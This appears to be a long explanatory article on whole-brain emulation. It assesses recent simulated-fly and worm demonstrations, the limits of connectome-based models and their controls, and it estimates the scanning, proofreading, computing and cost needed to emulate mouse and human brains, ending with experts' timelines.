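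On 5 September Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in Minecraft. Events in the game stimulated the simulated neurons, and their activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed or looked for food. According to 虎嗅网's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), the developers explained that hand-written rules helped drive the behaviour and that nobody had uploaded a mind. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) reports that a Coinbase software engineer said he was training the fly brain to play Doom, with each frame stimulating sensory neurons. Others tried Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

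Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop, in which sensation passes through the connectome and produces movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one song that it barely used its visual input and could not play other songs.

Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or used training to change its weights. Mineault writes that in those cases "the connectome is beside the point", because the training could have produced the behaviour with some other network. He thought getting a complete loop to work with intact wiring was still a research problem. Minnick and colleagues' model, which appeared the following month, comes closer because it has no trained parts, but its loop still relies on the hand-written steering rule.

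### Why none of these is a particular fly

Each whole-brain map comes from a single animal, so a model that uses one does contain something specific to that animal. But the modellers gave every neuron the same electrical properties, whatever its type. For that reason alone, the models probably fall short of the 2025 website's standard for a minimal brain emulation, which includes a diversity of cell types. Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. According to the essay on Eon's demonstration, that would mean Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, and so is any brain model that uses a wiring diagram.

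The mapped fly's memories are a bigger problem. If it had learned to avoid a smell, the simulated fly probably would not avoid it. Flies learn this by weakening synapses between the Kenyon cells and the mushroom body's output neurons, but the strength of each connection in the models is its synapse count multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, not a measured value. Even the counts are doubtful, because the software that processed the female brain-and-cord map found about 37 outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of another fly.

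The teams also checked their models against experiments on flies other than the one that supplied the map. Kaufman's proposed test for worms would suit flies well, with each group trained to avoid a different smell. To pass, the scan would have to capture the strengths of synapses as well as their number.

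## Control tests: when a lifelike simulation proves little

After Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, a team at the University of Washington built a deliberately absurd one. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly's body, which walked with highly realistic joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly's legs use more motor neurons than a worm has in its whole body. The team calls the model "scientifically meaningless" and offers it as a warning about lifelike simulations.

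### Where the learning took place

The sphinx works in a loop with three steps:

1. The simulated body has 148 sensors, which report the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing. The program mixes these signals at random and feeds them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, whether the real neurons detect touch, smell or posture.
2. The signals pass through a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, with strengths based on synapse counts and signs based on neurotransmitters.
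3. An artificial neural network, the motor decoder, reads the worm's motor neurons, of which Brunton and colleagues count 140. It turns their activity into forces on the fly's six legs.

The team trained only the decoder and left the worm's connections unchanged. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Here, a high score meant following the recorded leg movements of real flies.

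This shows that a simulated body can move like the animal even if its brain model does not work like the animal's brain, though people easily infer otherwise from a video. A large enough decoder can turn many kinds of brain activity into walking. The result does not show that emulation is impossible or that wiring is unimportant, and it applies less to models with no trained parts, such as that of Minnick and colleagues.

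eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, and its editors called the evidence for the paper's basic claim solid. In the public reviews, however, a reviewer pointed out that the team had left out an obvious control. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, but they did not try one. The reviewer suggested running the model with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system.

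The worm's wiring may have helped. Worms bend rhythmically to crawl and flies step rhythmically to walk, so two other reviewers suggested that the decoder might have used rhythms from the worm's circuits. The rhythm could also have come from the body, since Brunton and colleagues attribute the cyclic activity of the simulated neurons to signals from the stepping legs. If a scrambled connectome produced equally good walking, that would rule out any special contribution from the worm's wiring. One reviewer also suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that is not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

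The same reviewer asked how the team could have known its model was useless if the model had not been so obviously wrong. With a fly's connectome and the right sensory connections, the sphinx would have looked like a serious model of a fly, and watching it walk would not have shown whether the model was useless.

### Two circuits with the same output

The underlying problem is underdetermination, in which many different models fit the same data. Suppose that a stimulus always activates two neurons, A and B, equally, and that both connect to a motor neuron, M. Two circuits have the same wiring diagram but different strengths and signs:

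Circuit 1: M = 2A + 2B

Circuit 2: M = 6A − 2B

If the stimulus sets A and B to 1, M is 4 in both circuits. If it sets them to 3, M is 12 in both. We can't distinguish the circuits with recordings of this kind, however many we make, and any other pair of strengths that adds up to 4 would fit the data equally well.

Silencing B while A stays at 1 lowers M to 2 in circuit 1, where B was exciting it, and raises M to 6 in circuit 2, where B was inhibiting it. A new kind of stimulus would also distinguish the circuits. If A were 2 and B were 1, M would be 6 in circuit 1 and 10 in circuit 2.

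An uploaded person could have the same flaw if engineers fitted some of the copy's settings to the original's everyday behaviour. The copy might make familiar choices as the original did but choose differently in a situation new to both.

The difficulty also arises with real data. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, standard neural networks fitted ordinary recordings best but poorly predicted what happened when researchers used light to disturb particular neurons. Networks that included realistic connections between cell types predicted these effects better. Researchers can also inject current instead of silencing neurons. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, this can shift a rhythmic circuit's timing in ways that reveal the strengths of its connections.

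### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how many different circuits could produce one simple rhythm. They simulated the pyloric rhythm of a lobster's stomach, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order. Their model had one neuron for each group and seven synapses.

The team used five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, all with different electrical properties. They gave four of the synapses five possible strengths and the other three six, ranging from zero to strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage. They then simulated every combination:

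(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20% of the circuits fired their bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the normal range on all 15 features, and these included all 150 combinations of neurons. Two circuits had very similar rhythms, even though the strengths that the team compared all differed by at least a factor of three.

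Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum in a working circuit. The seventh, between two of the follower neurons, was above 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of working circuits. It is also weak in living animals, so the model was right about a value that matters.

This is partly good news for emulation, because a copy might behave normally even with some of its parameter values wrong. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so a circuit's parameter values have to suit one another. Reproducing a lobster's rhythm also gives a modeller very little reason to think that the model has that lobster's parameter values.

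Prinz and colleagues tested their circuits under one set of conditions, and they note that fewer might pass if the circuits also had to respond correctly to neuromodulators. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can show how much real ones vary. A later study of a modified version of the model, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels. This is a difficulty for anyone working from a connectome, which shows the synapses but not the channels.

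### What a few recordings can add

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar developed a theory of this problem in 2025. According to the summary in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can determine which is right.

This is encouraging for larger brains, since nobody expects to record every neuron in a mammal. But the theory assumes a known wiring diagram, and real maps contain errors. The recordings also have to be informative. In the example with A, B and M, recording all three neurons would not help if A and B were always equally active.

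### Three ways to tune a model

A rewired control can show whether the real wiring matters. But in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu shows that the result can depend on how the modeller chooses the values that a connectome leaves out.

In shared tuning, which Liu describes as current practice, the modeller adjusts the missing values until the real wiring works, then uses the same values for the scrambled version. In separate tuning, the modeller finds the best values for each wiring. Restricted tuning is the same as separate tuning, but limited to values consistent with measurements of the animal.

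Shared tuning can make the real wiring look better than a scrambled one even when the two are equally good. Suppose each wiring scores 90% with half of the possible settings and 50% with the rest, and how well a setting works for one is unrelated to how well it works for the other. If a modeller keeps only the settings with which the real wiring scores 90%, the scrambled wiring will average 70% with those settings, so the real wiring will seem 20 points better.

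Liu also derives the size of this bias for two equally good wirings whose scores follow a bell curve:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores across settings, and λ is a factor that is larger when fewer settings pass. If σ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the bias is about 0.04 when half the settings pass and about 0.09 when a tenth do.

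To check this, Liu labelled one scrambled wiring "real", kept the settings that suited it and compared it with other wirings scrambled in the same way. In all six sets of comparisons, the "real" wiring did better on average, by 0.015 to 0.18.

Liu ran another test on the motion-detecting network of Lappalainen and colleagues. Rotating its connectome by 180 degrees should produce a wiring that works almost as well as the original, because it would process each video as if it were upside down. With shared tuning, however, the rotated wiring's error was 32% higher than the original's. Liu also shuffled the connections in space, which destroys the structure that detects motion, yet the shuffled wiring's error was only 7% higher than the original's. Under shared tuning, a nearly equivalent wiring therefore scored worse than a damaged one. Retraining both wirings for 20,000 steps, starting from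 the original's settings, did not correct the order.

### Which claims about the fly survived

Liu then tested several claims about the fly's brain. The table shows how much higher the real wiring scored than a scrambled version on each test, where a perfect score is 1.

| Feature of the real wiring | Shared tuning | Separate tuning | Restricted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | No suitable measurements |
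| Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Output connections of the Kenyon cells | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The fly's compass is a ring-shaped circuit with one active patch, called a bump, whose position represents the direction the fly is facing. In a real fly, the bump persists in the dark. The model held a bump in 42% of 400 settings with the real wiring, but never with completely rewired connections.

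The claim about dopamine also survived. Liu's model of the mushroom body learned to associate 60 smells with reward or punishment. It retained these associations better when separate groups of dopamine neurons signalled reward and punishment, as they do in the fly, than when Liu mixed up the two groups' connections.

The claim about the Kenyon cells reversed depending on what share of the active ones were α′β′ cells, one of the three main types. The real wiring did better when the share was less than about 15%, and worse when it was above about 22%. α′β′ cells account for 17.7% of all Kenyon cells and are reportedly the easiest to excite, so their share of the cells that a smell activates should be higher than that. But the model learned best when the share was low, so a modeller who chose settings that made it learn would also have chosen an unrealistic share that happened to favour the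 real wiring.

Calcium imaging suggests a much higher share. A smell activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells in the connectome, 10% of the 1,771 cells of the αβ type and 7% of the 2,489 of the γ type:

275 / (275 + 177 + 174) = 44%

When Liu tried shares around this value, the model with the real wiring learned adequately under only one of 120 settings. Real flies learn smells well with this wiring, so something is probably wrong with the model. Liu agrees and does not treat the reversal as evidence that the fly is badly wired.

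The compass result is also limited because Liu varied only six values for the whole circuit. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, let training adjust every neuron separately. Even a compass with shuffled wiring could then remember a direction, although its activity formed a distorted loop instead of a round ring. A modeller with enough freedom to adjust the neurons can therefore make the wrong wiring work.

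### How to scramble a connectome

How the connectome is scrambled can also change the result. A degree-preserving control gives each neuron new partners but keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), Dhiman found that a connectome-constrained network learned faster than a simple random network, but the advantage disappeared against degree-preserving controls. That comparison covered only the first ten steps of training.

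Even this kind of control can introduce a confound. Park, in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026), let simulated animals evolve with either a simplified fly connectome or a scrambled one. The animals with the scrambled connectome did better. Scrambling had sent about a tenth of the smell neurons' output straight to the neurons that command movement, and this shortcut helped in the task. When Park scrambled only the connections in between, the result changed.

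A good control should scramble the feature under test and leave everything else unchanged. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models a larval fly's brain and shows why different questions need different controls. In the model, the number and strength of the connections largely determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined where inputs went.

Trained models can pass such a test. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), a network with a fly's wiring learned to control a virtual body faster and more accurately than a degree-preserving control with the same training. Training still supplied much of the skill, but unlike the sphinx's walk, this comparison gives some evidence that the wiring helped.

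### Six tests for a claimed emulation

These results suggest six tests for anyone who claims to have emulated an animal's brain.

| Test | What the modeller should do | Met so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen conditions | Predict activity and behaviour in situations that played no part in building the model | Partly |
| Silenced neurons | Predict the effect of silencing a neuron, then silence it in a living animal | Partly |
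| Rewired controls | Show that the model does worse with suitably scrambled connections | Yes, for some behaviours |
| Matched tuning | Tune the real and scrambled wirings equally, within measured limits | Yes, for a few circuits or features |
| Learning | Show that experience changes the model as it changes the animal | Partly |
| Individual differences | Reproduce what distinguishes one animal from another | No |

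Shiu's feeding model has the best record on unseen conditions, since it correctly predicted that taste neurons would have effects biologists had not expected. Creamer's worm model also predicted responses in new worms, but to the same kind of stimulation the team had used to fit it.

Silencing neurons in Shiu's model failed to identify some of the cell types known to be necessary for feeding. The BAAIWorm team removed parts from its model but did not make matching changes in living worms. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for different behaviours. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) searched a simulated fly's nerve cord for the smallest circuits that could perform two different tasks. Apart from the input and output neurons, which the search had to keep, the two circuits used 11 neurons between them and shared only three. Nobody could check a human upload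 by silencing neurons one by one in the original person's brain, so engineers would have to test their methods on animals and trust that they also worked for people.

Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly passes the rewired control, since it found far more of the odour sources with its real wiring. It does not pass matched tuning, because the real and rewired versions shared their settings, including a synaptic strength that Shiu's team had chosen using real wiring. Liu's dopamine result passes both, as it held up under restricted tuning. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained networks given only the connections between cell types, not those between individual neurons. Those networks predicted the activity of real neurons poorly, which is good evidence that the finer wiring matters for vision. But each of these results covers only one circuit or a few behaviours, so a model that passes for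 smell may not pass for sleep or courtship.

Training made Minnick's simulated fly turn away from a smell, but the fly linked the smell to the dopamine signal only after the team had rescaled one group of synapses. The signal also came from outside the simulation, whereas an emulation would have to produce it from its own activity.

The test of individual differences may be the hardest, because mapping errors can look like differences between animals. Yad and Nabila compared nine maps of the compass wiring from four flies. Some maps were of the same fly but were made with different software or were at different stages of human correction. Changing the program that detects synapses altered one fly's map by about 80% of the smallest difference between two flies.

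They also trained networks on the wiring of each fly to remember a direction. The networks were off by at most 1.6 degrees with their own wiring, but by 82 to 92 degrees with another fly's, about the same as guessing, which would be off by 90. Much of this failure came from how fragile the networks were, since changing every connection strength by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees.

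Adding noise during training made the networks sturdier but less precise. Yad and Nabila then moved these networks to other maps, refitting about 30 values each time. The typical error was still 57 degrees on a different fly's map and 61 degrees on a map of the same fly made with a different synapse detector. From these errors alone, a modeller could not tell whether the fly or the detection software had changed.

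## Estimates for mouse and human brains: scanning, computing and dates

The largest fly models use maps of roughly 170,000 neurons. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, and nobody has mapped the whole brain of either. Engineers can estimate fairly well how long the imaging would take, because they know how fast their microscopes run. They have much less evidence about how a brain changes as it learns.

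### The largest pieces mapped so far

As of September 2025, the largest piece of mouse brain with a map of its synapses was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. The MICrONS consortium, which made the map, had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse for nearly 19 hours in total. Schons estimates that the project cost $100 million, most of it for the mapping. The map is still rough, since by January 2025 people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output.

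In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a similar map of human tissue, which surgeons had removed from a woman's temporal lobe while treating epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and the original release included 104 cells that people had fully checked. The piece measures 1.05 cubic millimetres, and an average human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres is 1.2 million cubic millimetres:

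1.05 / 1,200,000 = 0.000000875, or about 0.00009%

The 2025 report gives this share as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. The first figure would be right for a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres. The second is almost 90 times too small, perhaps because someone wrote a fraction instead of a percentage.

Two American projects have been aiming for ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the total. Harvard University leads one, a $33 million study of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and the Allen Institute in Seattle leads the other. Changes in federal funding seem to have affected the Harvard project in early 2025, though the technical work appears to be continuing. More laboratories may soon be able to do this kind of imaging. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fly connectome, wants to apply the technology across biology, according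 to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

### Two ways to scan a whole brain

Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the maps of synapses so far. The fastest ones split their beam into 91 and scan many spots on a slice at once. Allowing for downtime and changes of sample, such a machine records 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. With voxels ten nanometres wide, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ of them. At the faster rate, one microscope would need

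(5 × 10¹⁷) / (2 × 10⁸ per second) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 80 years

Twenty microscopes could therefore finish in four years. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume:

80 × 2,400 = 192,000 microscope-years

The mouse figure is an estimate, because nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in this much detail, and it assumes that the microscopes run day and night. The 2025 report estimates from the pace of the Allen Institute's project that the scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes five years, or 200 to 250 microscope-years. This uncertainty carries over to the human figure. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that scanning a human brain would take 30,000 microscopes ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years, so the two human estimates are at least similar in scale.

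Finishing in ten years at the lower estimate would take about 19,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost between $9.5 billion and $190 billion, excluding staff and repairs.

The alternative is expansion microscopy, which uses a gel to swell the tissue. In the most complete demonstration so far, a method called LICONN enlarged mouse tissue about 16 times in each direction. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take 890,000 microscope-years.

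| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Finest detail | Under 10 nanometres | About 20 nanometres across, 50 in depth |
| Speed | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
| Time for a human brain | About 190,000 microscope-years | About 890,000 microscope-years |
| Equipment | $0.5 million to $10 million per microscope | A standard light microscope, much cheaper |
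| Molecules | Very little information | Labels for chosen proteins |

The last row matters most for emulation. With expansion microscopy, researchers can attach glowing antibodies to particular proteins, and the LICONN team used them to tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones and to find gap junctions. Another team has labelled more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain. Such labels could supply some of the synaptic signs and strengths that the worm and fly modellers had to guess.

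Expansion microscopy could also become much faster, because LICONN's speed depends on the microscope its makers used. The ExA-SPIM light microscope records 946 million voxels per second, about 56 times LICONN's rate, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It cannot yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine its speed with LICONN's detail, the estimate for scanning a human brain would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years. That is a hope based on two separate demonstrations, and each extra round of labelling would add to the time. Engineers would also have to handle a lot of gel, since Schons calculates that a human brain enlarged 24 times in each dimension would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

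### Tracing the neurons and paying for it

To turn images into a connectome, software has to follow each neuron from one image to the next, and it sometimes breaks a neuron in two or joins two neurons together. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so software that goes wrong in just 0.001% of images makes one error every two millimetres on average. Some human axons are far longer, running from the brain to the lower spine.

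People correct these errors by hand, which is called proofreading. In the human sample it took more than 3.5 hours per neuron. For a whole human brain, that would be

86 billion × 3.5 hours = 301 billion hours

or a year's full-time work for about 150 million people. Software is improving fast, however. In 2025 Google researchers described a system called PATHFINDER that increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. The same gain for a human brain would still leave nearly two million person-years of work, so human emulation depends on almost complete automation.

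Another approach gives each neuron its own molecular "barcode". E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to make mouse neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if there is a gap between them. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as single-colour methods. But the viruses have to reach the neurons while the animal is alive, and a good current virus reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. A person who wanted a barcoded scan would first need gene therapy in nearly every neuron.

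Mapping costs differ so much between species mainly because of proofreading. A zebrafish neuron costs roughly $100 to map, while Schons gives a typical figure of $1,000 for a mouse neuron, which has longer and more complicated branches.

| Cost per neuron | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
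| $0.10 | $7 million | $8.6 billion |

Only the bottom row puts the cost of a human connectome close to that of past scientific megaprojects such as the Human Genome Project, which cost around $10 billion in today's money. The table also slightly understates the cost of scanning a human brain, which has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but 2,400 times the volume, so there is roughly twice as much tissue to image for each neuron.

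The Wellcome Trust report estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons thinks that if software takes over nearly all the proofreading, which is the hardest part of the job, the first one could cost $200 million to $300 million and later ones $50 million to $75 million.

Compression could make storage a smaller obstacle. At two bytes per voxel, a human scan would produce about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes), a noticeable share of the world's digital storage. Researchers have compressed brain images by a factor of 128 without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (19 million terabytes), close to the scale at which large technology companies already work. The finished wiring diagram would be far smaller, at 1 to 10 petabytes (1,000 to 10,000 terabytes).

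### The computer that would run the copy

The amount of computing a copy needs depends on how much detail it must include, which nobody knows. For a human brain, the 2008 roadmap's estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The 2025 report covers two cases near the lower end of that range. In the simple case, each neuron is a single point, as in Shiu's fly model. In the detailed case, each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, and its synapses briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

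The first two rows of the table give the 2025 figures for an average mouse neuron. The other rows multiply them by 70 million and 86 billion, which assumes that a human neuron takes no more computing than a mouse neuron.

| | Simple neurons | Detailed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, one neuron | 0.3 million | 4 million |
| Memory, one neuron | 15 kilobytes | 30 kilobytes |
| Operations per second, mouse brain | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
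| Memory, mouse brain | 1 terabyte | 2 terabytes |
| Operations per second, human brain | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Memory, human brain | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |

One modern graphics chip (GPU) is fast enough to do the arithmetic for the mouse model, but it holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to eight of them. Memory is also the tighter limit at human scale. On the American supercomputer El Capitan, the simple human model would use 1.5% of the arithmetic capacity and 24% of the fast memory, and the detailed model would use 20% and 48%.

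Memory runs out first because most synapses are idle at any given moment. A mammal's neuron can have 8,000 synapses or more. A program that updated each one every tenth of a millisecond would make 80 million updates per neuron per second, far more than the table allows. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens in one step out of 10,000 if the sending neuron fires once a second. This avoids nearly all of the arithmetic, but the computer still has to keep every synapse in memory.

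The chips also have to send one another data on which neurons have spiked, and the links between them have improved slowly. Peak arithmetic speed has tripled about every two years, while link speed has grown 1.4-fold in the same period. Over 20 years, that comes to a factor of 59,000 for arithmetic and 29 for the links.

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran into this problem when it simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 GPUs (Lu and colleagues). The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. The simulated neurons also had only about 560 synapses each, while Schons thinks the true average is nearer 2,000.

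Neither case in the table includes neuromodulators or long-term learning, so a person copied to either specification could not form a new memory. Adding them would require more computer memory, because the computer would have to store each synapse's recent history. Even without them, the detailed human model would fill about 32,000 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, running the copy at normal human speed would cost about $64,000 an hour.

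### Why nobody can record a whole mammal's brain

Researchers can fill some of the gaps in a worm's wiring diagram by recording living animals. This is harder in mammals because light scatters in brain tissue, and even the best microscopes can pick out single living neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The record for a mouse is about a million neurons at once, at two images per second. That is little more than 1% of the brain's neurons, all of them near the surface. Electrodes are fast enough to record every spike and can reach deeper, but each probe detects only nearby cells and damages tissue when inserted.

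Human brain activity is even harder to record, because imaging single neurons requires adding genes that make them glow, which would be unethical throughout a healthy person's brain. Surgeons have instead inserted fine probes during operations that patients needed anyway. In one study of eight patients, Chung and colleagues recorded 596 neurons in total, at most about 100 at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

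Even with a perfect instrument, the amount of data would be hard to handle. Schons calculates that filming a whole human brain at single-neuron resolution, 100 times a second, would generate 10 petabytes every second. Three hours of filming would produce about 108 exabytes, or 108 million terabytes.

The remaining option is to infer a neuron's activity from its structure, and some evidence suggests that this can work. Holler and colleagues measured synapses in slices of living mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that the larger ones were reliably stronger. Schons hopes that machine learning can go much further. He compares the task to speech recognition, where the program Whisper learned to turn sound into text by training on 680,000 hours of recordings with transcripts. For brains, the training data would be many pieces of tissue whose activity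 researchers had recorded before mapping their structure.

MICrONS is the main example so far, and it covers one cubic millimetre of one region. Schons suggests a programme of about $50 million to $100 million to test the idea, which he calls speculative and unproven. The worm results are a reason for caution, because wiring alone predicted the worm's responses poorly until researchers fitted the connection strengths to recordings. Molecular labels might close part of that gap. Biologists can also learn something about human neurons by keeping slices of surgically removed tissue alive and testing individual cells with electrodes.

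### The unknown rules of learning

The rules of plasticity are the least understood part of whole-brain emulation. Modellers have good equations for a neuron's activity from one millisecond to the next, and for how a synapse weakens or strengthens over a few seconds of heavy use, but they know far less about lasting changes.

The best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, says that a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one and weaker if it spikes just after. A common version is

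change in strength = A × e^(−d/τ) if the sender spikes first

change in strength = −B × e^(−d/τ) if the receiver spikes first

where d is the time between the two spikes, A and B set the largest possible change, and τ is often around 20 milliseconds. With that value, spikes 10 milliseconds apart have about 61% of the maximum effect, and spikes 60 milliseconds apart have only 5%.

This rule leaves out how fast the neurons are firing and whether their spikes come in bursts, both of which also affect the outcome in experiments. Newer versions include groups of spikes or the calcium that enters the cell. All of these rules adjust existing synapses, but brains also grow and remove connections over days and weeks.

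These rules are hard to discover because they describe how synapses change, and microscopes that can show every synapse in a piece of tissue can image it only once. Biologists need to see the same synapses before and after an experience, ideally in an animal behaving normally. They can follow a few synapses in a dish, but rules found there with artificial pulses may not hold in a brain that sleeps and gets stressed. The slower changes also involve long chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which are hard to observe without disturbing them.

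The rules are probably much the same in everyone, apart from genetic differences, so researchers might need to work them out only once, though they would have to scan each person separately. But the scan would not show whether they had got the rules right. A copy with the wrong rules could wake up with all its old memories, and then its memory, and possibly its character, could go wrong over the following weeks.

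Schons's budget for emulating an insect comes to about $100 million. It has figures for recordings, connectomes and a virtual body, but for the growth and pruning of connections, and for interacting neuromodulators, he enters a question mark and "highly uncertain - no guess". The $100 million is therefore closer to the price of a very good model with limited learning than to that of a full emulation. Any estimate for a mouse or a person presumably has the same gap.

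### Blue Brain and the digital twins

The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain in detail was the Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005. Related goals became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years.

A recent Blue Brain model (Reimann and colleagues, 2024) covers part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. It has 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of those in a rat's brain, and 14.2 billion synapses. The team had no connectome, so it generated one. It filled a virtual block of cortex with 60 types of neuron at realistic densities, connected them wherever their branches came close enough, and removed connections until the number of synapses matched real tissue. It also adjusted the ion channels until single cells behaved like those in laboratory recordings.

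The finished model produced realistic background activity and responded to simulated whisker movements on about the right timescale. It also passed a harder test by reproducing the results of experiments in which biologists had switched off certain neurons with light. However, its wiring is only statistically realistic and doesn't match that of any real rat. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac criticised the project for this. The team also checked the model partly against data from other parts of the cortex. As with the lobster circuits, many other settings might have matched the recordings equally well.

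Blue Brain produced useful software and data, and later modellers of the mouse cortex have learned from its methods, but it did not produce a working rodent brain. It had far more money than the worm projects but, like them, started before anyone had the necessary measurements. Lack of funding therefore cannot be the only reason for the slow progress on the worm.

Some newer projects build "digital twins", an engineering term for a computer model kept matched to one real machine. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how the neurons would respond to films that were not in its training data. The team could also adapt it to a new mouse by retraining only the parts that handle input and output. This advances the study of vision because researchers can try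 thousands of images on the model, then test the most interesting ones on the animal. But the network's internal structure is unrelated to the mouse's wiring, so by the 2008 definitions it is a simulation.

The Fudan model is also a twin, based on Jianfeng Feng, the mathematician who led the work. The team used scans of his brain to set the density of neurons in each three-millimetre cube and the probability of a connection between any two cubes. The model's individual synapses were drawn at random from those probabilities, and a cube that size contains nearly two million neurons on average. The team tuned the model until its activity resembled the activity in Feng's scans, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model also predicted his ratings of how emotional various pictures were, with a correlation of 0.655.

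That second result is striking, but the team trained the model to predict such ratings, so the result does not mean that the model contains Feng's feelings about the pictures. The 2026 review that the University of Warwick summarised assesses a copy by how much of one living brain researchers have measured over time. By that standard, the model has the right number of neurons but almost none of the detail that makes them Feng's. Such a twin might help a doctor plan brain surgery even if it preserved no memories.

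### When experts think it could happen

Neuroscientists disagree about whether a preserved brain contains enough information to make a copy. In a 2025 survey of 312 neuroscientists by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, about 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses, rather than finer molecular details. Respondents gave a median probability of around 40% that a successful emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain. Many therefore seem to think that the brain stores memories in its wiring but doubt that anyone could rebuild a working mind from it.

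In the same survey, the median estimates for when emulation would become feasible were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons, who has spent more time on the engineering than most neuroscientists, is more optimistic.

| Forecast | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Schons, optimistic | Mid-2030s | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
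| Median neuroscientist | About 2065 | About 2125 |

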